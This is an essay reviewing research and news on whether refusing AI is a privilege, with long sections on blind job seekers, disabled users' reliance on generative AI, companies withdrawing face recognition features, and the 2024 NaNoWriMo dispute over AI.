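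Haimson thinks experience explains much of this. Facial recognition often misclassifies trans and nonbinary people, for example, and some diagnostic systems can keep disabled people from care they need. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because Black participants viewed AI more favourably than white participants did, despite well-documented racial bias in AI systems. Haimson suggests they may be hopeful or pragmatic about technology in spite of the harm. Their more favourable view is consistent with the lower rate of opting out among Black non-users in the Household Pulse data, and it is a reason to be careful about generalising about what "marginalised people" think of AI.

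People who dislike AI may use it anyway. Haimson's main worry is that employers and hospitals will require people to use systems they distrust. Even when nobody requires it, people's use of AI may not match their attitude towards it. Of the 15 queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, eight never used generative AI, but one of those eight felt neutral about it, while another artist strongly disliked it and still used it now and then. Negative attitudes among disabled or trans people are therefore weak evidence of how many refuse AI, but much better evidence against the idea that only people with nothing at stake criticize it.

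Critics of refusal might reply that they meant only the refusers they hear from, who write essays, give talks and sit on university committees. Those people are probably better off than most, since these are things that better-off people do. No respondents in these surveys were asked whether they had ever urged anyone else to give up AI, so the results can't show how people who do so compare with those who quietly avoid it.

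### Looking for work without AI

What people lose by refusing AI is harder to measure. Researchers could copy the study of social media by Aral and colleagues, offering rich and poor users money to give up AI for a month and comparing the sums they accept with their incomes. Interviews can show how people come to lose out by refusing, though they can't produce figures like these.

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in mid-2024, ten of them unemployed. About 55% of blind and low-vision people in the United States are not employed, and according to one study cited in the paper, only 28% of those looking for work can complete a job application on their own.

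These job seekers believed that employers used AI to discard applications that lacked the right keywords, and some used tools of their own to find those keywords. One pasted job descriptions into a word cloud generator to see which words the employer used most, because keeping track of repetitions in a long advertisement was tiring. Another asked ChatGPT what keywords it would look for.

Others refused, including an unemployed participant with low vision who had applied for more than 20 jobs in the past year. This participant did not use AI in the search, explaining, "I would rather them not use AI technology to screen me either". The participant worried that an automated filter would reject everyone who said they didn't drive, while a human reader might still invite them to an interview. The participant also hoped to help set a standard for hiring without AI.

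The principle is attractive, but an employer cannot see that an applicant has refused to use AI. It sees only a less polished application, if it sees the application at all. Like the lone abstainer in the imaginary job lottery, this applicant may be giving up a good part of their chances for a protest the employer never notices. As a partial remedy, Imteyaz and colleagues propose that employers record how many people opt out of automated assessments and treat a high number as a sign that the system is inaccessible.

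Another participant lost much less by refusing. This person, who was totally blind, had found a full-time job through an informational interview and one further interview, with a relative's help on the résumé. The participant had tried AI once and was "astounded" at how effective it was, but had managed without it. Two cases are too few to generalize about blind job seekers, but they fit the critics' account of what people lose by refusing quite well, since the person who did fine without AI had human help.

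Imteyaz and colleagues argue that refusal means something different for blind people. Sighted people who decline AI tools can still fill in a form without them. A blind person may be rejecting a tool that never worked properly with a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud). The refusal is then "entangled with exclusion". Participants could not take accessibility for granted even in well-known products. One said ChatGPT's earlier problems had been fixed but wondered whether they would come back.

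This makes it hard to say how much someone loses by such a refusal. An applicant who stops using a half-accessible tool gives up little, because it was of little use to them. The larger loss came earlier, when the tool's makers failed to make it accessible, and it would be odd to blame the applicant for that.

AI may be worth less to poor people than to rich ones, although the privilege objection tacitly assumes it is worth about the same to both. When one blind participant tried LinkedIn's AI feature for writing a professional biography, the drafts kept listing programming languages the participant didn't know, such as Java, and stressed a mental health background the participant wasn't trying to advertise. Giving up a tool like that may save time. Ford and Ford also cite a survey of 1,000 American and British adults in which people of higher status used chatbots more for writing, coding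 and analysis, while people of lower status used them more for entertainment and general questions. If this pattern holds, many poorer users currently have less to lose by refusing. This gives defenders of refusal only limited support, because the same people might have a lot to lose if someone showed them how to use the tools well.

The people interviewed were fairly comfortable with technology, so the study probably misses the blind people who find AI tools hardest to use. It also didn't test whether applicants who used AI got more interviews. Chatbots have improved a lot since 2024, so people probably give up more by refusing them now than they did then.

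### Which engineers can afford to object

Refusing to build AI has a more obvious downside, since people can lose their jobs for it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people, mostly experienced software engineers, who had had ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. The systems they worried about included military drones, workplace surveillance and payday lending, and many did not involve AI.

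When Widder and colleagues asked what had made it easier or harder to act, people often mentioned money. One respondent's entire answer about what made it harder was "Money." Acting was easier for a respondent who was single and had little debt, and for another who had enough savings to drop a client. An interviewee whose father had recently died could manage without the pay because of the life insurance, and another had parents who promised to keep him from becoming homeless. People with children, medical conditions or high living costs found it harder to act.

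Immigration status mattered too. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer, may have to leave the country if she loses her job and can't find another quickly. One interviewee said people in this position end up taking whatever is available.

This strongly supports the claim that people in insecure positions have more to lose by refusing, and it comes from a well-paid profession. The engineers surveyed had an average of 17 years' experience. If they often feel unable to object, cleaners and warehouse workers presumably find it even harder.

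Still, some engineers in insecure positions refused covertly. One respondent, whose employer wanted a system for getting past spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. Another only pretended to finish the task. Widder and colleagues traced this behavior to a feeling of powerlessness, and the people who did it were often also looking for other jobs. If people without savings tend to refuse secretly while people with savings resign and explain why, refusal will look more like a privilege than it is.

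Employers can also change how risky it is to refuse. At one respondent's company, nobody had to work on military software. At other companies, engineers felt they needed seniority before they could ask for a different project. A written right to refuse gives a junior engineer on a visa nearly as much freedom as a senior colleague, provided managers honour it and don't hold the request against her later.

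Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns and wanted to talk about them, so their results can't show how many engineers stay silent for lack of money. They also didn't compare the incomes of those who refused and those who gave in. Of the 115 respondents, 80 were men and 10 were women.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners. Women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often than their colleagues did, and also reported feeling more able to address them. This is surprising if disadvantage makes people keep quiet. One explanation is that people can belong to a marginalised group without being short of money, as a well-paid woman with savings does. Another is that people who feel able to raise a concern may still be unable to afford to quit over it.

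### When opting out really is a privilege

So far the refusers have mostly turned down tools they could have used, but the blind job seekers could not opt out of the software that screened them. For people in their position, the ability to refuse AI would be an advantage, and richer people often have it.

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2024), in *Analog Privilege*, names this advantage in her title. She defines analog privilege as the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from a human being instead. A family that pays a private therapist, for example, stays out of the data that child welfare agencies use to predict mistreatment, while a family that gets the same care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may be flagged. Lévesque sets out when being inside or outside a system indicates power:

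| | Beneficial system | Detrimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Included | By choice: power | Against one's will: vulnerability |
| Excluded | Against one's will: vulnerability | By choice: power |

Most talk of a "digital divide" concerns the left-hand column and assumes that inclusion is good. Lévesque focuses on the bottom right. *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)* (Lévesque, 2024) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handles posts that may break its rules. For most users, software decides. A fraction of one percent, all of them prominent, get up to four layers of human review, and their posts stay up in the meantime. Senior executives likewise tend to get their jobs through headhunters and personal contacts, which bypass the software that filters résumés.

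Here the critics are right that opting out is a privilege, but that doesn't mean anyone should stop doing it. If a résumé filter treats people badly, a well-connected candidate does not help the others by submitting to it. Lévesque proposes extending the advantage to others through a "right to be an exception", which would give people a human decision based on the merits of their case, not their wealth or status. Haimson similarly recommends that institutions disclose when they use AI and let people opt out without penalty. Both proposals would cost money, and Lévesque accepts that humans could not individually review everything people post on social media. A universal right would therefore need limits, and well-connected people are usually good at making sure they qualify.

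Her table has no cell for people who voluntarily give up a *beneficial* system, the people at the centre of the privilege objection, because it treats exclusion from such systems as involuntary. Using the table to judge a refusal also requires first deciding whether the AI is good or bad for the people concerned, which is usually what the argument is about. The answer may depend on the period considered, since a chatbot may be useful to a student this week and bad for her education over four years.

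Lévesque has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Mind One's Own* (2026), a notice of a forthcoming paper, she argues that elites can resist the pull to hand their thinking over to AI, while entry-level workers are pressured to use it and stop developing professionally. The Household Pulse figures seem to conflict with this, since the richest and best-educated Americans use AI the most. Both can be true if elites control *when* they use it. A partner at a law firm might let AI summarise documents but write the important argument herself, while a trainee with a quota has to use it for both. Surveys that count users and uses can't measure that control, so the idea is plausible but there is little evidence for or against it so far.

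### Teachers, students and the pressure to use AI

A similar contrast exists in universities. A professor with tenure can refuse AI and lose little except time. A contingent teacher, on short contracts that the university may not renew, might have essays from several classes to mark for low pay, in a department that expects her to use AI. She may need to use it to survive in the job. Tenured colleagues who urge her to refuse and offer nothing else are doing what York complained about in people who told everyone to leave Facebook. They could take on some of her marking, or object to the department's expectations themselves, since they risk less.

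Critics similarly accuse writing teachers who refuse AI in their classrooms of withholding help from the students who most need it. A student who works nights, or who is writing in her third language, has more reason to use a chatbot than a classmate with free afternoons and a parent who edits their essays. The teachers respond by asking what conditions push students towards AI.

A college controls many of the conditions that lead students to use chatbots. If students use them because three papers are due in the same week, staff can move the deadlines. If they use them because nobody else will read a draft, the college can pay for smaller classes or a writing centre. In both cases the chatbot substitutes for time or feedback that students lack, and giving them the chatbot makes it easier for the college to keep leaving those needs unmet.

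The weakness of the reply is that criticizing staffing levels doesn't help a student in time for an essay due on Thursday. If her teacher bans AI and changes nothing else, the ban harms her more than it harms a classmate with free afternoons. The undergraduates in *Four Types of LLM Reliance* who rejected AI on principle kept to their decision even under time pressure, which is admirable, but unlike her, they had chosen to go without it.

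Unlike students, teachers can set the rules for a whole class. A student who gives up AI alone may fall behind classmates who use it. If everyone writes in the classroom without AI, with the teacher there to help, nobody gains an edge by using it, and students who work nights have less to finish at home. A take-home ban that the teacher can't enforce rewards the students most willing to break it. Even a classroom ban needs an exemption for students who can't read the question without software that reads it aloud.

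## What disabled users lose when an AI tool is withheld

A teacher who bans AI can exempt a student who needs a screen reader because she knows her class, but a company that withdraws a feature from millions of people knows much less about who depends on it. Critics of refusal often point to disabled people, and the deprivation objection looks strongest in their case. It applies when the tool meets a need that they have few other ways of meeting. Research on disabled people's use of generative AI gives some idea of when that is true.

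### What disabled people do with generative AI

Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues (2023), in *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility*, describe an early experiment on themselves. From March to June 2023, seven accessibility researchers, some of them disabled, looked for chances to use AI to meet their own access needs or to make their work accessible to others. They kept notes, met weekly and analysed one another's entries. To stay anonymous, they presented the results through characters with invented names.

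"Mia", who has brain fog from a chronic illness, asked a chatbot to summarise academic papers. The summaries were often completely wrong. One misrepresented a paper Mia knew well as advice to consult caregivers instead of chronically ill people. The chatbot was more useful for formatting references. It made mistakes there too, but Mia found it much easier to correct a reference than to write one.

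"Sam", who is autistic, worried about sounding wordy and anxious in messages at work, and had GPT-4 rewrite them. Trusted peers often preferred the originals and called the new versions "robotic". Sam preferred the new ones anyway and felt "immense relief". If someone took the tool away, Sam would lose that relief.

"Jay", a legally blind software developer, wanted to build an app for trading stocks. ChatGPT described the layout of an existing app, which he found very helpful, and wrote some starter code. He could read the code but couldn't check how the result looked on the screen. When he made a graph with an AI coding assistant, a colleague he showed it to told him it made no sense at all.

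Glazko and colleagues concluded that AI helped them least when checking its work required the same kind of help they had wanted from it. This problem remains even though models make fewer mistakes than they did in 2023, because any particular mistake is no easier for Jay to see. He could ask a second model to check the first, but that helps only if the two make different mistakes.

*I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups with a total of 20 disabled people, recruited partly through American disability organisations. Seventeen of the 20 used generative AI, most commonly for accessibility.

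Some participants would find their AI tools hard to replace. Nicole, a totally blind designer, gives a chatbot detailed instructions and gets back visual prototypes, which she had struggled to produce for years. Thomas, who has lost his sight and part of his hearing, used to rely on Seeing AI, a free Microsoft app that narrates a user's surroundings, and would repeatedly retake photographs without knowing what was wrong. He now uses Be My AI, an image describer in the app Be My Eyes. It told him that his thumb was covering the camera.

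Others could get help from people but preferred not to. Kim, who has chronic fatigue and dyslexia, appreciates human help but says it makes her "feel more disabled". Ethan, who is deafblind, has to train helpers, and some get nervous or upset. Lex, who is neurodivergent, began running emails through ChatGPT after a professor yelled at them for being unprofessional. These people would lose something without AI even though somebody could help them.

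Amy, who is deaf, used AI to transcribe classes because her school did not provide transcription. She thinks that without it she might have had to retake a course. She needed transcripts while the school wasn't providing them, though a defender of refusal can fairly say that the school should have paid for captions.

None of the participants trusted the tools unconditionally. Fran, who has gastrointestinal and psychological disabilities, generally doesn't trust AI but uses it because it "creates access in a world that is fundamentally inaccessible". Such distrust is a weak reason to withhold the tools, since the people who use them have already taken it into account.

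Disabled users also spend more money and effort, and give up more privacy, to get the benefits than other people do. Johnson and colleagues call this an *accessibility tax*. Amy was not earning and found the paid version of ChatGPT too expensive. Nicole once sent a chatbot a screenshot of a form and asked which items she had selected. It told her to look for the red check marks, and she had to remind it that she was blind. Jasmine, who is deaf and mainly uses American Sign Language, would like to sign to an AI model and get English back, but the tools she knows take speech or text, which is partly why she doesn't use them.

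Like some of the blind job seekers, people whose tools work badly would lose little if the tools were withdrawn. Sophia, who has severe hearing loss, rejects generative AI partly because of the energy and water it uses. Johnson and colleagues suggest that she can do so because she has other means of access. That may be so, but she also complained that a transcription service was inaccurate and slow and charged extra beyond a monthly limit, so her refusal may owe as much to the quality of the product as to objections to the technology.

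The focus groups establish that the first premise of the deprivation objection is true of some people, and that how much they lose depends on who else would help them and on what terms. The groups can't show how common any of this is, because they included only twenty people, most of whom had joined a study about AI because they used it.

### Checking a description you can't see

The problem Jay ran into is most serious for blind people who use AI to describe images. A model may *hallucinate*, or confidently describe something that isn't there, and a blind user may have no way to notice. Johnson and colleagues summarise a study by Adnin and Das, who interviewed 19 blind people. The interviewees knew about such errors and kept using the tools, but avoided them for medical and financial decisions.

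Thomas had a similar worry that the app might call a 200 banknote a 20. He also avoids scanning documents that might be private. He can't tell whether a document is private until someone reads it to him, so he may ask a person he trusts.

When the stakes are low, an unreliable description is usually better than none. An app that mistakes a friend's dog for a sheep does little harm. But if it misreads a medicine bottle, the user may be worse off than with no app, because she might otherwise have asked a neighbour. This risk gives a company some reason to hold back a feature until it works, but less reason to withhold image description in general, because blind users already seem to distinguish between low-stakes and high-stakes uses themselves.

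Designers can also make errors easier to catch. Glazko and colleagues suggest occasionally producing a tactile version of a chart or screen layout so that a blind developer can feel whether it is right. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, an opinion column in a computing magazine, recommends regulation to give disabled people accessible ways to check AI results. Facebook was more cautious with its photo descriptions. Screen reader users had told the company that accuracy mattered most, so it left out anything it could not identify reliably and began every description with "May be".

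### Facebook stops naming friends

Facebook's automatic photo descriptions were part of the best-documented case of a company taking something from blind users by refusing a technology. Screen readers can read out a written description of a photo, but many people who post photos never write one. In 2016 Facebook began generating descriptions automatically. The first version recognised 100 common concepts, such as trees and mountains. By January 2021 the number had passed 1,200, according to Meta's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions* (2021). The descriptions also named people in the photo if they had agreed to let Facebook recognise their faces.

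In November 2021 Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system. More than a third of daily users had opted in, and the company promised to delete over a billion stored records used to match faces to names. Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users would still give the number of people in a photo but would no longer identify them.

In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), Meta's vice president of AI, announced the change and admitted that blind users would lose something valuable, being told that the face in a photo belonged to a school friend or former colleague. He said this had to be weighed against growing concern about face recognition as a whole, when regulators had not set clear rules. Meta would keep using the technology for narrower purposes, such as helping people unlock their accounts.

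The descriptions had identified people in only about 4% of photos, but those probably included many of the pictures blind users cared about most. Blind users had told Meta that they wanted more detail about photos from friends and family and less about the rest.

Meta could not easily have kept the feature for blind users alone. To tell a blind person which of her friends is in a picture, Facebook needs templates of her friends, most of whom can presumably see. Keeping templates for everyone who might appear in a blind user's feed would have meant keeping a good part of the database Meta wanted to delete. Pesenti did leave open the possibility of face recognition that runs on a person's own device and sends no face data to a server. Meta also encouraged users to tag people by hand, which gives a blind person the same name without face recognition, but only if somebody adds the tag.

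Meta's description of the feature still omits the names and carries the notice from November 2021. Meta has since looked at using camera glasses to name people instead.

### Microsoft makes an exemption for its own app

Microsoft's Face API, a service that other companies can build into their own software, could infer a person's emotional state, age and gender from a picture, along with details such as hair, facial hair and makeup. In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering these features to new customers and gave existing ones until June 2023 to stop using them.

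Microsoft said customers could misuse the inferences to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It said inferring emotion was a particular problem, because experts don't agree on what emotions are, and the link between a facial expression and a feeling varies between situations and groups of people. But it thought the same abilities could be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios", and said it would keep them in applications such as Seeing AI.

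The exemption makes sense if the concern is misuse, since a blind person who wants to know whether her colleague is smiling is not using the tool to screen job applicants. But if a program can't tell what people feel from their faces, it can't do so for a blind user either, and she is less able to notice the mistake. Andrew McStay, who studies emotional AI, made a related criticism in Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*. He suspected that the withdrawal was an easy win for Microsoft because the product was faulty and bad for its reputation. He also pointed out that the withdrawal covered only the Face service, not the company's other work on emotion.

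In practice, Seeing AI seems only to describe how a face looks, and the user can draw her own conclusions about how the person feels. In a demonstration for Lighthouse Guild, an American charity for people with sight loss, James Fala points his phone at a colleague and hears that he is a 32-year-old man with brown hair and a beard, "looking neutral". A sighted person might say the same after a glance.

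The exemption has lasted. AppWisp's *Seeing AI*, a copy of the app's Android listing, shows an August 2025 update and still advertises estimates of "age, gender, and expression". Face recognition remains restricted for other companies. According to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*, only customers and partners that Microsoft manages can use the service, and they must apply.

### OpenAI and the faces in Be My Eyes

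Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over video. In 2023 it started testing an AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that describes images. OpenAI was worried about privacy, so it restricted what the model would tell users about people's faces. That summer, Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the New York Times that he had started getting messages from the app that faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. He thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

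OpenAI partly agreed. That September it said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe people's features without identifying them by name. Be My AI is still in use, and five participants in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups used it.

Mosen's argument is strong, but it doesn't support every use of face recognition. A sighted guest at a party can see that the woman by the window is about sixty and laughing. He recognises her if they have met or if she is famous. Otherwise, he has to ask her name. Equal access would therefore give a blind guest a description of anyone in the room and the names of people she knows, but not the names of strangers, since the sighted guest doesn't have those either.

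### Who gets an exemption, and who else can use it

All three companies had to decide how to keep a useful tool available to disabled people while withholding it from everyone else. An exemption needs rules for who qualifies and who checks. Some other people will still get hold of the tool, so the exemption should also limit the resulting harm.

One approach is to ask users to prove that they are disabled, though this would add to the work disabled people already do to get access. Schools ask for proof when they allow extra time in exams, and it works fairly well where staff know the students. A technology company would have to collect medical evidence from strangers, some of whom have no diagnosis. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible* notes that the Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't require a diagnosis, since it also protects people whom others treat as disabled.

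An exemption for disabled users is also hard to limit. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports an interview in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that blind people's most common request was to know who was in the room with them. A group for veterans with brain injuries, whose members struggle to remember whom they are talking to, had asked for something similar. Older people might benefit too, as might people who are just bad with names, and an exemption for all of them would cover much of the population.

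Microsoft attached its exemption to a product instead. A blind person who uses Seeing AI doesn't have to prove anything, and any checks apply to companies. Firms that want to use Microsoft's face recognition have to register and select a permitted use, and Microsoft may later ask them to reconfirm the details. This is much easier on disabled people, but it puts a lot of trust in the company that does the checking, and the only exempt application Microsoft named in 2022 was its own.

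An exemption for Seeing AI also extends to sighted people, who can download the app for free. But they gain almost nothing from an app that guesses a stranger's age, because they can guess it themselves. The Face API was dangerous because an employer or a shop could build it into a system that judged thousands of people automatically, and an app that describes whoever is standing in front of a phone is poorly suited to that.

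The reverse is true of identifying strangers. A sighted man whose glasses can identify a woman on a train has gained a power that hardly anyone had before. So an exemption can tolerate a lot of leakage when the tool gives disabled people an ability that most others already have, but very little when it would give everyone a new one.

This favours limiting what the tool does over limiting who may use it. To recognise someone by name, Seeing AI needs the user to first take three photographs of them, close up and in good light. It can then announce a friend or co-worker, but it only describes strangers. A sighted person can do no more with the app than a blind person can, so nobody has to check users' eyesight. Most of the people whose faces it stores will probably have noticed being photographed.

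An exemption of this kind can answer the deprivation objection for a single feature, if disabled users can get it easily and the feature doesn't rely on the system the company is trying to shut down. Naming friends in Facebook photos did rely on the system Meta was shutting down, at least as Meta had built it. Someone also has to keep paying for the exempt tool, which may be harder once the company has given up the larger business that supported it.

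An exemption is much harder to design when the refusal covers generative AI as a whole. Nicole, Lex and Amy mostly used the same chatbots as everyone else. When Lex asks ChatGPT to make an email sound professional, the request is identical to one from a salesman in a hurry, so no limit on what the tool does could block the salesman without also blocking Lex. A school or an employer could still exempt particular people from a ban on use, but it would have the trouble of checking who qualifies. An exemption would not help if builders refused to make the chatbots, because there would be none to use.

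### When accessibility is the way in

Defenders of refusal have another reason to be wary of exemptions. A company that wants the public to accept a surveillance tool may benefit from offering it to disabled people first, because opponents will then seem to be attacking disabled people. Meta's plans for its camera glasses illustrate this concern.

In 2021 Pesenti wrote that the long-term role of face recognition "needs to be debated in the open". By May 2025 Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag for its glasses. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes it as a way to identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. According to MacRumors (2026), citing the New York Times, an internal document proposed releasing Name Tag first to attendees of a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. It also proposed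 launching during political turmoil, when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other things.

Meta did not release the feature at the conference. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for it in Meta's AI app, according to *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (Campbell, 2026). The app was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed the code a day later, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). In July Bosworth confirmed the company was still considering face identification. He said blind users were asking about people they knew, and that Meta did not intend to build a central database of faces.

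The document is good evidence that Meta meant blind people to be the first users but not the only ones, though it doesn't show that their need is invented. Facebook was identifying friends for blind users years before Name Tag, and Pesenti acknowledged that they valued it even though he had good reason to play it down. In August, Moon (2026) reported in *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses* that Meta was giving that many pairs to an Irish sight-loss charity. This gift is also hard to interpret, because the glasses may do a lot of good but are also good publicity for a product that Meta sells to everyone.

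The difference in scale matters more than the motive. If Meta had switched Name Tag on for everyone with the app, and only one person in a hundred had used it to identify strangers, that would have been 500,000 people, or 33 for every pair of glasses in the Irish gift. The real number would be lower, since many of them presumably don't own the glasses. A benefit to blind users could justify a tool for blind users, but it can't justify letting so many other people identify strangers.

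So the worry about surveillance is a reason to oppose the second stage of a plan like Meta's, but not necessarily the first. Campaigners could ask the company to agree, before the first release, to recognize only people the user has saved, keep face data on the device, and release no wider version without a separate public decision. If Bosworth is right about what blind users want, they would lose very little under those limits. A company that rejected the limits would have to explain what else it wanted the feature for.

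Some disabled critics do not want to be used as anyone's excuse. Blind people also have another reason to care about the answer. Strangers' glasses could identify them too, and blind people are less likely than sighted people to notice that someone is wearing a pair.

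## When disabled people refuse AI offered in their name

In 2024 a writing organisation defended AI partly on behalf of disabled writers, and many disabled writers were furious.

National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo, was an annual challenge to write 50,000 words of a novel in November. At its height, hundreds of thousands of people took part, and they decided for themselves whether they had won. In 2023 the nonprofit that ran it told participants they were welcome to use AI to help their creative process, but that having ChatGPT write the whole novel "would defeat the purpose of the challenge".

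The organisers went further over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. They wrote that they neither supported nor condemned any approach to writing, but that "the categorical condemnation of Artificial Intelligence has classist and ableist undertones", according to 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’*. (Ableism is bias against disabled people.) They gave three reasons. Some writers can't afford to pay people for feedback, so AI is a practical choice for them. Some "brains and ability levels" need outside help, and it is wrong to expect every writer to do everything independently. Finally, publishers offer fewer contracts to underrepresented minorities, who may then have to self-publish and pay the costs upfront. This last reason supports using AI only if AI lowers those costs, which the organisers did not try to show.

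Four members of NaNoWriMo's writers board publicly resigned, according to The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war*. One of them, the novelist Daniel José Older, called NaNoWriMo's position "vile, craven, and unconscionable". Ellipsus, a sponsor that keeps generative AI out of its writing software, withdrew its support. Another sponsor, Dabble, said in *Moving Forward* (2024) that it had not known about the statement and disagreed with it. Some people were suspicious of a third sponsor, ProWritingAid, which sold software that could rewrite a user's text with AI.

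Disabled writers were among the angriest critics. C. L. Polk, a disabled fantasy novelist, said the organisers were in effect claiming that disabled people don't have what it takes to create art. In Boss Rush's *NaNoWriMo’s AI Stance is a Blow to Disabled Creators* (2024), a disabled writer and former NaNoWriMo volunteer described working on their craft for 15 years and took offence at the idea that disabled people need AI to write as well as everyone else. In a post collected by the newsletter Craft & Practice, one critic accused the organisers of "weaponising the disabled identity" to guilt people into supporting their choice.

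The organisers revised the statement several times. According to File 770, a science fiction news site, they added that there were "bad actors" in AI and that AI was too big a category to endorse or reject as a whole. They eventually declared neutrality. In 2025 they announced that the nonprofit was closing. In Publishers Weekly's *NaNoWriMo Nonprofit Shutters* (2025), the interim director pointed to a six-year fall in participation, so the dispute over AI was at most one cause.

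### What each side got right

"Condemning AI is ableist" can mean that the people who condemn it are prejudiced, or that disabled people would suffer if everyone acted on the condemnation. The organisers had some grounds for the second claim, because Lex and Sam used chatbots to rewrite their emails and messages and would lose something if they had to stop.

But the organisers' wording was an accusation against the critics themselves, and many of them objected because AI companies had trained their models on authors' books without permission, which has nothing to do with disability. Mignon Fogarty, who hosts the *Grammar Girl* podcast, uses AI and writes a newsletter about it. She wrote in AI Sidequest's *NaNoWriMo's big AI mess and me* that she did not object to letting writers do what they want. She resigned from the board anyway, because people have legitimate reasons to oppose AI that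 are neither classist nor ableist. She also thought the example of paid feedback was odd, since nobody needs feedback during a month-long sprint in which even bad writing counts.

The fantasy writer Cass Morris replied to the statement point by point in a resignation letter, *No More NaNoWriMo* (Scribendi, 2024). Morris pointed out that writers can get free feedback from critique groups and online communities. That is true, though not for everyone, and it was embarrassing for an organisation that connected writers to forget it. A critique group expects its members to turn up and read one another's work, and someone with chronic fatigue may not manage either.

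Disabled writers were right that the statement was insulting. Plenty of them had written novels without AI, and the organisers seem to have had no evidence that disabled writers needed it. But some critics overstated their case. Morris, citing disabled friends, denied that generative AI helps disabled people to write, but some disabled people do use it for that. The Boss Rush writer could not imagine "lowering myself to depend on an AI", which is a fair standard to set for oneself but unkind to people like Lex.

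Many people thought NaNoWriMo's real motive was money. The writer Sarah Gailey, who also cut ties with NaNoWriMo, argued this in Stone Soup's *Some Thoughts on NaNoWriMo* (2024), and Fogarty, more hesitantly, noted that many of that year's sponsors were AI companies. The evidence is circumstantial, and a bad motive would not make NaNoWriMo's argument false, since professional editors would be expensive even if ProWritingAid had paid for the statement.

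Unlike the job applicants in the lottery, NaNoWriMo's participants were not competing with each other. A disabled writer who used AI to reach her 1,667 words a day did not hurt other participants' chances, so people who wanted a ban needed other reasons, such as the treatment of authors whose work trained the models or the point of the challenge.

Emily Harstone, who has learning disabilities and has made her living as a writer for a decade, agreed in *On AI and Accessibility* (Harstone, 2024) that the organisers had misused the language of social justice. But she was more alarmed that some authors had taken the statement as permission to attack disabled writers, a side effect both camps had missed. These authors argued that tolerance of bad spelling and grammar had led to excuses for AI, so it was time to defend standards. One commenter assumed that anyone who wrote ungrammatically was a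 bot, although bots usually write grammatically.

Harstone also stopped using ProWritingAid, because she disliked its new AI suggestions and worried that using it could get her into trouble with magazines that ban AI writing without defining the term. A ban like that can hurt a disabled writer who has herself refused generative AI. Similarly, the University of Virginia warns that professors who change their exams for fear of cheating may harm students who do badly in oral or in-class tests. Magazines could prevent most of the harm from their bans by saying that spelling and dictation tools are allowed.

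### Useless inventions and useful ones

Disabled scholars and designers had complained about unwanted help for years before NaNoWriMo's statement. In 2019 the designer Liz Jackson coined the term *disability dongle* for a "useless solution to a problem we never knew we had" (Jackson, 2019, *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle*).

In *Disability Dongle* (CASTAC, 2022), Jackson and two co-authors describe a shoe that guides blind people by vibrating. An Indian engineer began developing one in 2011, and a few months later students in Texas appeared on the news for inventing a similar shoe, which one of them demonstrated in a blindfold. The engineer's company website presented his shoe as an advance on the white cane, which had hardly changed in a century. Jackson and colleagues reply that blind people have kept the cane for so long because it is cheap and it works. After the Indian shoe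 went on sale, reviewers complained they couldn't get it to navigate. By 2021 an Austrian company was selling a system of obstacle sensors for shoes at €3,200.

Another favourite example is the stair-climbing wheelchair. One model costs $40,536, according to The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry’s Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn*. A ramp would serve every wheelchair user who came to the building, and people with prams. The disability advocate Imani Barbarin, quoted in Stimpunks' *Disability Dongles* (2021), objects that such inventions create access for individuals rather than for everyone, so only the wealthy would have complete access.

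Designers often respond by involving disabled people, but Jackson and colleagues object that the designers usually choose the problem first and then look for disabled people to comment on the solution. Their criticism is fair to many student projects, but they also apply it to the Austrian company, although one of its founders has a visual impairment. If even his involvement doesn't count, it is hard to see what an inventor could do to avoid the charge. The simplest test of whether a product is a disability dongle is whether disabled people keep using it, as they have with Be My AI but did not with the first vibrating shoe.

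*Technoableism* is a broader idea, from the philosopher Ashley Shew's 2023 book *Against Technoableism*. Stimpunks' *Technoableism* quotes a definition of it as faith in technology combined with the belief that getting rid of disability would be good. People who hold this belief treat disability as a fault in a person and technology as the repair. Shew does not oppose the technology itself, and wants people to see it as a set of tools that are sometimes useful. Her practical advice is in the title of an excerpt from the book, *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It’s Not Always Technology* (Shew).

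Technoableism helps explain why people can reasonably disagree about a tool like the one that rewrote Sam's messages. An office that expected autistic employees like Sam to run every message through a chatbot would be demanding that they hide their autism. Sam's own choice to use one is different, but each colleague who makes the same choice may strengthen the expectation that others will too.

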